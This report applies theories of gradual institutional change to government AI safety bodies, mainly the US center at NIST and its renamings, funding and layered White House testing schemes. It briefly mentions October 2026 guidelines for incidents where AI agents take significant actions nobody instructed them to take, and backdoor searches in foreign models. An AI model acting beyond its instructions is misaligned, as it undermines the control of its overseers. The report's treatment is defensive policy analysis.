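# How AI safety institutions are hollowed out or repurposed: layering, drift, conversion and displacement

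## AI safety bodies and the four ways institutions change gradually

An AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems and works to reduce their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Because the official names have changed, this report calls the two bodies "the UK institute" and "the US center".

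A government that has lost interest in an AI safety body's original work can abandon that work without abolishing the body. It can assign the staff other work, open a rival office, or leave the body's instructions and budget unchanged as the technology advances. Political scientists who study slow institutional change group these approaches into four mechanisms: layering, drift, conversion and displacement. They developed these categories by studying parliaments, pension schemes and electoral districts, years before any government had an AI safety institute.

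### What the bodies do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three sat inside government, did technical work, and dealt only with the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to other departments. None had regulatory powers. An institute of this kind cannot order a developer to hand over a model or hold back a release, so it relies on developers to grant access to unreleased models voluntarily, through contracts or memoranda.

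Most of the work is evaluation. Evaluators give a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the synthesis of a toxic chemical, and record what the model can do and how it behaves. Testing before public release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The US center examines unreleased models and works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* It also tests released models. NIST announced that in April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

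Araujo and colleagues placed three functions around evaluation: research, standards and cooperation. Much of the research concerns testing itself, because a model's score can vary with the choice of questions and the number of attempts. In its report AI 800-3, for instance, NIST argued that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results. Work on standards mostly produces voluntary guidelines for developers. In October 2026 the US center, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The practices include narrow access rights for agents, ways to cut an agent off quickly, and independent outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Cooperation covers joint tests, such as one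 the US center ran with the UK institute, and membership of an international network of similar bodies.

### How the first institutes arose

The model came from Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million, to help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. In about seven months, the emphasis had moved from building and adopting AI towards testing it for danger. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration saw the gravest risks in "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They worried about both deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

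The American institute was much smaller, with around a dozen staff in October 2024 and $10 million in funding for 2024/25, according to Araujo and colleagues. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Other governments adapted the idea in different ways. The European Union gave its AI Office the power to regulate the whole AI market and assigned safety to one of the office's several units. Canada set aside C$50 million for an institute. France opened an evaluation centre as part of a policy that put innovation ahead of safety, and Singapore redirected an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre.

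Some analysts disliked the institutes' narrow remit from the start. Araujo and colleagues recorded complaints that the institutes neglected national competitiveness and innovation, and other complaints that they neglected fairness and bias. Others thought the institutes duplicated existing standards organisations or were too close to the companies whose models they tested. Analysts therefore disagreed about the institutes' purpose before any government changed it.

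### Four parts that can change separately

It helps to take such a body apart into its legal shell, its mandate, its resources and its practice.

The legal shell is the legal basis, place in government and budget line that make the body exist formally. The US center has stayed in the Commerce Department through both name changes.

The mandate is the set of goals and tasks that the government formally gives the body. NIST's official page for the US center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its current tasks. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign systems, and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The Commerce Department had already revised the mission along these lines in 2025.

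Resources are money, staff, equipment and leadership. The US center receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of a November 2026 Associated Press story. Araujo and colleagues gave the same figure two years earlier. The center has also lost staff.

Practice is what people in the body do from day to day: which models they test, what they publish and to whom they answer. It is the hardest part to observe from outside, and the evidence on it is thinner. The Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST had issued the incident guidelines only three weeks earlier, so the halt seems to concern reports on particular AI systems, not everything the center writes. The same story relies on two anonymous former officials for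 its claim that the White House had asked center staff to report to it informally. An earlier CNA article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report by the news site The Information that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center about six months before. If these accounts are right, the lines of authority changed without any change to the center's formal position.

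Any of the four parts can change while the other three stay the same. Someone who reads only the organisation chart and the official task list will see the shell and the mandate, but can miss that the body has lost its best evaluators or stopped publishing their findings.

### Where the theory comes from

For a long time scholars of institutions were better at explaining why rules last than why they change. A common explanation was path dependence. Once a country has settled on a pension system or an electoral law, people arrange their savings, careers and parties around it, those who benefit use their gains to defend it, and switching gets harder each year. On this view, almost all important change happens in short crises, which scholars call critical junctures, when the usual constraints loosen and politicians can choose a new path.

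In 2005, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen listed the kinds of gradual change that this picture leaves out. A few years later, Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* added an account of what causes them. It opens with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish but never did. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one let in life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. No single step was revolutionary, but together they turned a stronghold of landed aristocrats into a defender of civil liberties.

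Mahoney and Thelen start their explanation from power. Institutions distribute resources unequally, so somebody always has a reason to alter them, and those who benefit must keep mobilising support to preserve them. Rules also need interpretation, since no drafter foresees every case and the people who apply a rule often did not write it. Mahoney and Thelen argue that gradual change happens in the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. This gap seems wide for an AI safety body, because "safety" has no settled technical meaning and somebody has to decide which risks are worth testing for.

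### The four mechanisms

Each mechanism fits into a sentence:

- Layering: someone adds new rules or bodies on top of an existing one or beside it, and the additions change what the old one does.
- Drift: an institution's rules or resources stay the same while the world changes, and so its effect changes.
- Conversion: those in charge direct an existing institution to new goals, through reinterpretation or new leadership, without replacing it.
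- Displacement: someone removes existing rules or bodies and puts others in their place.

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish the four kinds of change by asking what happens to the old rules and whether new ones are introduced. A dash marks a question they leave open.

| Mechanism | Do the old rules go? | Do people neglect them? | Do they work differently? | Do new rules arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
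| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |

The table has a "No" for layering on whether the old rules work differently, but Mahoney and Thelen write that added rules change how the original ones structure behaviour. Most likely, the "No" refers to the immediate change, and the effect on the old rules comes later.

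A hypothetical example illustrates the four kinds of change. A country founds a laboratory to test packaged food before it is sold. Legislators list six harmful bacteria in the founding law, require the laboratory to publish every result, and describe its general purpose as "good food".

Under layering, the ministry opens a fast-track office beside the laboratory, where producers can file their own test results. The laboratory works as before, but fewer samples reach it each year. Under drift, the law and the budget stay the same, but producers move into chilled ready meals, where a seventh bacterium thrives. The staff still test on schedule for only the other six. Under conversion, a new director decides that good food means food that sells abroad. The law does not change, but the same chemists now measure shelf life for exporters. Under displacement, legislators replace the testing duty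 with a labelling scheme, and the laboratory either closes or stays open with nothing to do.

The example is simpler than real cases because it has a clear founding law. Many government bodies work from a task list that a minister can rewrite by announcement. Rewriting the list looks like displacement if the list counts as the rule, since one rule replaces another, but like conversion if the rule is the underlying legal basis. Mahoney and Thelen define the mechanisms in terms of rules, though some of their examples are organisations, such as the YMCA, which new leaders turned from a mainly religious mission to broader community work. Applying their scheme to an AI safety body therefore requires deciding which parts of the body to treat as the institution. Mahoney and Thelen also tie each mechanism to two conditions: how easily opponents can block a change and how much room the rules leave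 for interpretation.

### Hollowing, repurposing and strengthening

Hollowing means that a body loses staff, money, authority or output while continuing to exist in law. It can result from more than one mechanism: the fast-track office diverts samples from the laboratory, and an outdated test list leaves the laboratory with little to find. A budget cut fits the scheme less neatly. It resembles drift because the rules stay the same but achieve less. However, drift in Mahoney and Thelen's sense comes from a failure to respond to outside changes, whereas a budget cut is a deliberate act.

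Repurposing is the ordinary word for conversion, although adding enough new tasks to the old ones can have the same effect. In the Associated Press story, critics of the US center's new ties to the White House feared that officials would alter or silence findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expected that closeness to the president would bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right, since a repurposed body may be well funded and busy.

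Gradual change can also strengthen a body. Legislators could give the food laboratory the power to recall products, and the director could read "good food" broadly enough to cover pesticide residues. Even drift could help. If packaged food took over the market, the laboratory's unchanged duty to test it would cover most of what people eat. Mahoney and Thelen take a real example from the political scientist Robert Lieberman. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and made it weak as part of a compromise. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law expansively. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

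Singapore's Digital Trust Centre may be an example of conversion among AI bodies, in this case towards safety. Araujo and colleagues noted that the government had redirected the centre to work on safety and evaluation, though they had too little information to judge how far the change went. They did not themselves classify it as a type of institutional change.

No published work appears to have applied the four categories to AI safety bodies. The closest is a 2021 paper on AI governance in general, which predates the first institutes. It uses historical institutionalism, the school to which Streeck and Thelen's categories belong. Describing an episode in the US center's history as drift or conversion is therefore a new judgement, which others may dispute.

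### The US center from 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: The US government announces the AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: NIST announces the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which eventually brings together more than 280 organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.
- May 2024: The institute publishes its strategic vision.
- August 2024: The institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their models.
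- January 2025: President Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- April 2026: The center hires a director and dismisses that person within days, as El Comercio reported; Chris Fall takes the post.
- 29 May 2026: NIST announces that the consortium is now the NIST AI Consortium, with a wider scope.
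- July 2026: Fall resigns after three months and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
- August 2026: Congress begins to ask why the center has stopped releasing reports on the safety of AI systems.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in favour of "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).
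- 12 October 2026: The Information reports a plan to move three senior officials of the center, by now called CAISSI, to the White House.
- 16 October 2026: The center and two security agencies publish the incident guidelines.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that the White House has asked center staff to report to one of its offices informally, in a story that also ran as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

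## Conversion: the same organisation given new goals

Mahoney and Thelen define conversion, the redirection of an existing institution to new goals, as "the changed enactment of existing rules due to their strategic redeployment". Unlike drift, which needs only neglect, conversion requires people to deliberately exploit an ambiguity in the rules to get the results they want.

### Apprentices in Germany

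German vocational training is a classic example of conversion. According to Thelen (2003), in *Institutions and Social Change*, the imperial government introduced the Handicraft Protection Law in 1897 to strengthen small master craftsmen as a conservative bulwark against the growing workers' movement. The law organised the craftsmen into chambers with compulsory membership, which could limit how many apprentices a firm took, set the length of their training, and withdraw privileges from firms that trained badly. Organised labour had no part in designing the law, and the Social Democratic Party opposed it.

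By the 1980s the same system had become central to cooperation between unions and employers. Because the chambers examined apprentices and certified their skills, craft firms did a fair amount of real training. As a side effect, many of the workers the chambers certified later joined social democratic unions, which came to see more advantage in winning a say in the system than in abolishing it. After 1945 firms and chambers revived apprenticeship with little debate. Laws passed in the 1950s required the chambers to include employees in their decisions on training, and a 1969 law gave unions a stronger voice in the national rules. In 1984 unions and employers rewrote the occupational profiles for the entire metalworking industry by consensus, even during the industry's biggest strike since the war.

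The case combines conversion with other kinds of change. Industrial firms built a training system beside the craft one, which Thelen calls layering, and the 1969 law was a new rule. Some historians also view the 1897 law more favourably, as an attempt to help craftsmen compete, which would mean the purpose changed less. Still, training inside firms under the supervision of chambers survived two world wars and several changes of regime, while its supporting coalition and its purposes changed almost completely.

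### What makes conversion possible

Mahoney and Thelen stress two conditions for conversion. The first is an ambiguous mandate. For instance, a rule that tells chambers to supervise apprenticeships leaves open whose interests the supervision should serve. The second is a group with a reason to exploit the ambiguity, often a new coalition that has taken power or a new principal (the person or office the body answers to).

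A third condition, implicit in their account, is that the new coalition has some reason to redirect the institution rather than abolish it. The institution may have skills, contacts or a reputation that would take years to rebuild, or the coalition may lack the power to abolish it.

The US center met all three conditions in early 2025. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, set out three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to demonstrate and spread its practices, and to support institutions, communities and coordination around it. This mandate was vague because each goal depended on the meaning of "AI safety". NIST had set the center up at President Biden's direction, so a later president could direct it to pursue other goals.

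Axios (2025) reported in February that the new White House had different priorities for AI, namely innovation, national security and competition. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The center's staff were not invited to the summit. The administration was also targeting the center in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. Most of the center's staff were probationary because the center was new.

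The center nevertheless survived, at least in the first round. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry, and the staff's technical expertise. The resistance in Congress made the center harder to destroy, and the expertise made it more useful to keep. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had even signed an agreement to work with the center, while his cost-cutting drive, DOGE, threatened its staff. Howard Lutnick, the incoming Commerce Secretary, had no obvious wish to lose NIST's experts. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised the agency as having "some of the greatest scientists in the world", according to Fortune (2025).

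### The first change of wording, March 2025

Officials began to change the center's language three months before they changed its name. The center worked with outside researchers through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, whose members sign a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST. In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also dropped work on authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material. In their place it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Another reprint, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI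 Safety" Focus*, adds that the earlier agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models.

The exact wording comes only from Wired's report. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, offers some independent support for the general direction, reporting in April that the president's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. Both accounts describe the instructions researchers received, but give little idea of how much anyone's research changed as a result.

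If Wired described the agreement correctly, it's a small but clear example of conversion. The consortium kept its name, its members and its place at NIST, and the center kept "safety" in its name for three more months.

### The mission texts, task by task

The Commerce Department renamed the center in June 2025 and gave it six tasks. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists them in full. The table compares them with the center's 2024 strategic vision and NIST's August 2024 announcement of its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column gives the differences on the center's official page as of late November 2026.

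| Area of work | 2024 documents | June 2025 statement | Page in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Joint research with Anthropic and OpenAI on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | "SI" for "AI" |
| Testing for danger | Capabilities and safety risks in general | Risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | "SI" for "AI" |
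| Guidelines and standards | Safety practices, better metrics and tests | Guidelines for security; help for industry with voluntary standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" for a named laboratory |
| Work with other agencies | Better national coordination on safety | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | No change |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among the stated goals | Their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and hidden behaviour; the state of international competition | "SI" for "AI" |
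| Work abroad | A global network of AI safety institutes | Defence against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; US dominance of AI standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" for a named laboratory |

The comparison is limited because the 2024 documents state broad goals, while the 2025 statement lists tasks. For example, the 2024 goals don't mention foreign systems, but someone at the center may still have examined one.

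Much of the technical work stayed. The center still makes voluntary agreements, tests models for dangerous capabilities and writes guidelines. The department kept a large part of the original programme by naming cyber and biological risks in 2025, since these had been among the main worries of the governments that met at Bletchley in 2023.

The department dropped the general commitment to safety. The word "safety" appears in the June statement only in the center's former name. The strategic vision had started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety, and none of the six tasks replaces that principle. The phrase "demonstrable risks" also narrows the range of risks, because it seems to favour dangers that evaluators can show in a test today over those expected from future systems. However, the department introduced its examples with "such as", so staff can study other risks.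 They appear to have done so in the October 2026 guidelines on AI agents that act without instructions, a risk the list doesn't mention.

International work changed the most. In 2024 the center was helping to build a network of institutes to coordinate on safety. A year later the department told it to represent American interests, resist foreign rules that it considered excessive, and "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The same staff could do either job, but advocating for one country's industry has a different aim from working with other countries on safety.

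The assessment of foreign systems is harder to classify because the department's list includes two kinds of work. A search for backdoors in a Chinese model uses the same skills as any other security test and could protect users anywhere, but a report on "the state of international AI competition" has little to do with protecting anyone from AI.

Lutnick's comments went further than the tasks. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This was a poor description of the center's work, since it never had the power to regulate and its guidelines were voluntary. But his comments are good evidence of how the new leadership wanted the public to see the change.

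### The same contracts with new terms

Officials can keep a policy instrument but change its purpose, as the agreements with developers show. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

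The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the developers had not released. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators could see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

The stated purposes had shifted, though. In 2024 NIST described research on "capabilities and safety risks" and planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 it cited national security and the need to understand "the state of international AI competition". It still expected the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", but no longer used the word "safety" or mentioned the UK institute. An engineer testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks might notice little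 difference, but the results now also help the government compare US companies with foreign rivals.

### The consortium's new scope, May 2026

More than a year after the revised agreement, NIST also renamed the consortium. Its original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy AI" (The National, 2026). NIST said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, and that "reorienting the consortium" would help carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the new aims include an "ecosystem" for evaluating AI, investment in science that uses AI, and wider use of American-developed AI systems.

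The six groups assigned to the work fit this description only loosely. One drafts standards for testing AI systems. Another develops tools for assessing risks, a third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a fourth designs templates for documenting data, models and tests. A fifth shares methods for measuring chemical and biological dangers. The sixth studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive data, flawed reasoning and other weaknesses of language models. None of the six focuses on promoting American products, and most could have fitted in under the organisation's old name.

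The group on the weaknesses of language models is the closest example of conversion within a single project. Misinformation and bias were typical concerns of the "responsible AI" agenda that NIST had removed from the members' agreement a year earlier. The group now studies them in partnership with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and NIST says the aim is to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis. The researchers may well ask similar technical questions, but the intended users are now the intelligence services.

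It's hard to judge how much the consortium's practice has changed, because few outsiders know what it was before. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had never published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, so NIST altered the group's formal terms. Strictly speaking, the case therefore combines conversion with the replacement of one rule by another.

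### "Super intelligence": a new name for the same tasks

The center's new name, adopted in autumn 2026, refers to "Super Intelligence", a term that AI researchers generally use for systems far more capable than humans. Taken literally, the change looks like a second conversion, more dramatic than the first, in which the government gave the center a futuristic new subject.

However, the rest of the government changed its vocabulary at the same time. President Trump signed his order on the term on 29 September. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), first went online nine years ago, but NIST last edited it the day after the order. The National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, also describes its AI funding on a page now called *Super Intelligence*. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents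 and recordings to report that NASA managers pressed staff to change the agency's communications and digital systems quickly. NASA did not become a superintelligence laboratory, so the new word alone is weak evidence of a change at the center. Even NIST did not replace the old term everywhere. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, kept its name.

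Comparing the task lists gives a clearer answer. NIST's current page lists the same six tasks as the Commerce Department did in June 2025, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". In two places, "NIST staff" has replaced the Information Technology Laboratory, a separate division of the agency. This change may reflect an internal reorganisation, and it could have been made at any time in the seventeen months between the two texts.

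The work also continued. On 24 November the center asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "SI-driven uplift" (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift usually means the additional ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack or working with a pathogen. It was a familiar subject in AI safety long before the vocabulary changed.

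So the autumn renaming was not a conversion, at least on the evidence of late November, but there are two reasons for some caution. First, besides replacing one term, officials moved "Innovation" ahead of "Standards" in the title and put "Advancing" in front of it. They may have meant to signal a priority, or just wanted a pronounceable acronym. Second, the new term adds an ambiguity that someone could exploit later. If a future director took "super intelligence" literally, hardly any model now in use would fall within the mandate. NIST plainly doesn't read it this way, as its page still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, an ordinary Chinese model from June 2026.

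### What did the 2025 renaming mean?

Observers disagreed about the 2025 change from the start. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described a move away from the term "safety" but described the center's main role as "more or less the same", since it would continue to evaluate models, sign agreements and help with voluntary standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that Congress still had to give the center enough resources and authority.

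A month later, Carvao (2025) took the opposite view in an opinion piece, calling the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He argued that the government had abandoned an approach built on long-term risk reduction and public accountability for one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

The case for continuity explains the center's later record well. The center has obtained American companies' unreleased models with the safeguards removed and looked for ways to misuse them, which a body that existed only to promote those companies would have little reason to do. Events before the announcement also fit this case. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, officials had planned a name that kept the word "safety", and an early draft of the press release gave the center largely the same responsibilities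 as before. This makes it harder to treat the final name as the product of a settled doctrine.

But a list of the activities that continued leaves out the reasons for doing them. It doesn't adequately explain the task of resisting foreign regulation, which had no counterpart in the 2024 goals, or the revised agreement of March 2025. FedScoop and Carson were also responding to a press release, before anyone could see how the new leadership would run the center. Carson's group wanted the center to survive, and it's easier to win support for an institution if its mission appears to have backing from both parties.

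Carvao's reading explains those additions and the consortium's later turn towards adoption, but it explains the dangerous-capability tests less well. His contrast between risk reduction and innovation also omits a third purpose, national security, which runs through nearly all of the June statement. Security officials can worry a great deal about the misuse of a model without caring much about public accountability or the long-term future. Carvao may also overstate how broad the center's work had been, since critics complained as early as 2024 that the first institutes paid too little attention to fairness and bias.

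The two sides disagree partly because those who see continuity look at what the staff do, while Carvao looks at the goals the work serves. In conversion, the new leadership usually keeps the organisation because it wants the existing activity. The German chambers, for example, went on supervising apprentices long after the political purpose of doing so had changed. The continued testing is therefore compatible with conversion. A much stronger objection would be that the goals had not changed either, but the mission texts make that hard to maintain.

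The 2025 change is probably best described as a partial conversion. The government kept the testing programme, narrowed its stated focus from safety to security, and gave its results additional uses in economic and geopolitical competition. Someone who treats the center's published task list, rather than its legal basis, as the rule would call the change part displacement and part layering, but on either view the same organisation now works towards different goals.

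The tasks can also conflict, and the texts don't rank them. Suppose evaluators find that a popular American model gives real help to people who want to make a biological weapon. Their duty to assess risks is a reason to document the finding and tell the developer and other agencies. But publishing it would give foreign regulators an argument for restricting an American product, which the evaluators are also supposed to guard against. How the center settles such cases would reveal more about its goals than any mission statement, but it reportedly halted publication in 2026, which makes these cases very hard for outsiders to see.

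## Layering: new rules and bodies placed on top of the old one

When the Commerce Secretary renamed the US center in 2025, he also made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Between June and November 2026, President Trump and his staff left all of the center's tasks in place but added a classified testing scheme, a pact with six companies, a task force and, reportedly, an informal reporting line to the White House.

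Reformers often use layering, adding new rules or bodies to an existing institution, when its defenders can protect the old rules but can't block additions.

### A private option beside a public pension

In 1978 Britain's Labour government started the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), which paid workers a pension linked to their earnings on top of the flat-rate one. Margaret Thatcher's government proposed abolishing it in 1985 but dropped the plan after strong opposition. The Social Security Act 1986 kept the scheme but let employees leave it for a personal pension run by a private firm. For those who left, the government paid part of their National Insurance contributions into the new pension and added a bonus for the first few years. Several million people switched to personal pensions.

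SERPS paid current pensioners out of current contributions, so each person who left immediately reduced the money available to the public system, while the government still owed the pensions people had already earned. Leavers also had less reason to defend the scheme at the next election. Streeck and Thelen call this process differential growth, in which the new part expands faster than the old one until it dominates. The case isn't pure layering, because the 1986 Act also cut future SERPS benefits. A later government replaced the scheme in 2002.

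### How an addition changes the older body

In government, the effect usually begins when a new office receives a task close to one an older body already performs, so outsiders can choose which to deal with. They favour the one that can make decisions or has the president's attention. The older body then sees fewer cases and hears about fewer problems. Its best staff follow the interesting work to the new office, and legislators become less willing to fund the older body as it produces less.

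A new body can also take over decisions while the older one keeps doing the same work. A laboratory may run every test as before but matter less, because officials elsewhere now choose which products to test and what to do about the results.

An AI safety body is especially vulnerable to losing access to models, because developers submit them voluntarily and preparing a model for outside testing takes their engineers' time. If a second office offers developers more in return, they may stop submitting models to the first.

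### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to about 50 organisations. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, this release and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the Trump administration's approach to AI. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026.

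In Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, Trump rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security questions. The full text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain the word "safety".

Section 2 deals with defense against cyberattacks. Military and intelligence bodies must protect their own systems, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, must issue directives for the rest of the government. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Other clauses cover grants and hiring security specialists. Trump gave neither NIST nor the Commerce Department any part in these tasks. The center lost little by this, since defending government networks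 had never been its job.

Section 3 comes much closer to the center's work. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, share the lead. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director). The order doesn't name the center.

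Under section 3(a), the three lead agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, designating each model, or both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST is not on this list, so the center's evaluators have no guaranteed say in the decision that depends most on their kind of expertise.

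Section 3(b) requires a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. Mondaq noted that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days of access, and that Trump gave no criteria for choosing partners.

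The partner clause could draw developers away from the center. A hospital network or bank that receives a powerful security model early can fix its software before attackers get similar tools, so a place on the list is valuable. The center can test a developer's model well, but it has no comparable role in deciding who gets the model next.

Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. In this respect the new scheme is no stronger than the center, since both depend on developers' consent.

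Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 preserves agencies' legal powers and makes the work subject to available appropriations. Trump thus left the center's position unchanged and provided no new money for the additions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for its clearinghouse. It also found that the resources and roles for technical work such as benchmarking were unclear.

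Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum with a similar division of labour. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry to protect data centers and advanced AI. The NSA was to do its part through its AI Security Center, and the work could include joint testing and research.

The order's testing scheme covers only cyber capabilities. It doesn't affect the center's work on biological and chemical risks, and the center can continue its own cyber tests.

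### What existed by the August deadline

The lead agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the benchmarking process and the framework. The White House struggled to settle who should run the work. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave, which would take more technical expertise out of the administration.

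A White House official nevertheless said on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not, but the White House would not release it or say when companies would start using it. It had still not done so on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

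The government had a finished document by August, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had a working testing programme or how much the center had contributed. The lead agencies had to consult NIST, and its evaluators may have done much of the technical work behind the classified benchmarks. In that case, the order would have transferred much more of the authority over testing than of the work itself.

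### Later additions

NIST announced its own evaluation platform just before the deadline. The platform, AI Technology Evaluation, will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). NIST already described testing and evaluation as work of the whole agency. If another NIST laboratory runs the platform, the center will have a second group of evaluators beside it, under the same director, but if the center runs it, the platform will just expand the center's own work.

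The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies promised four safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They would monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor would assess both, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports. The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards".

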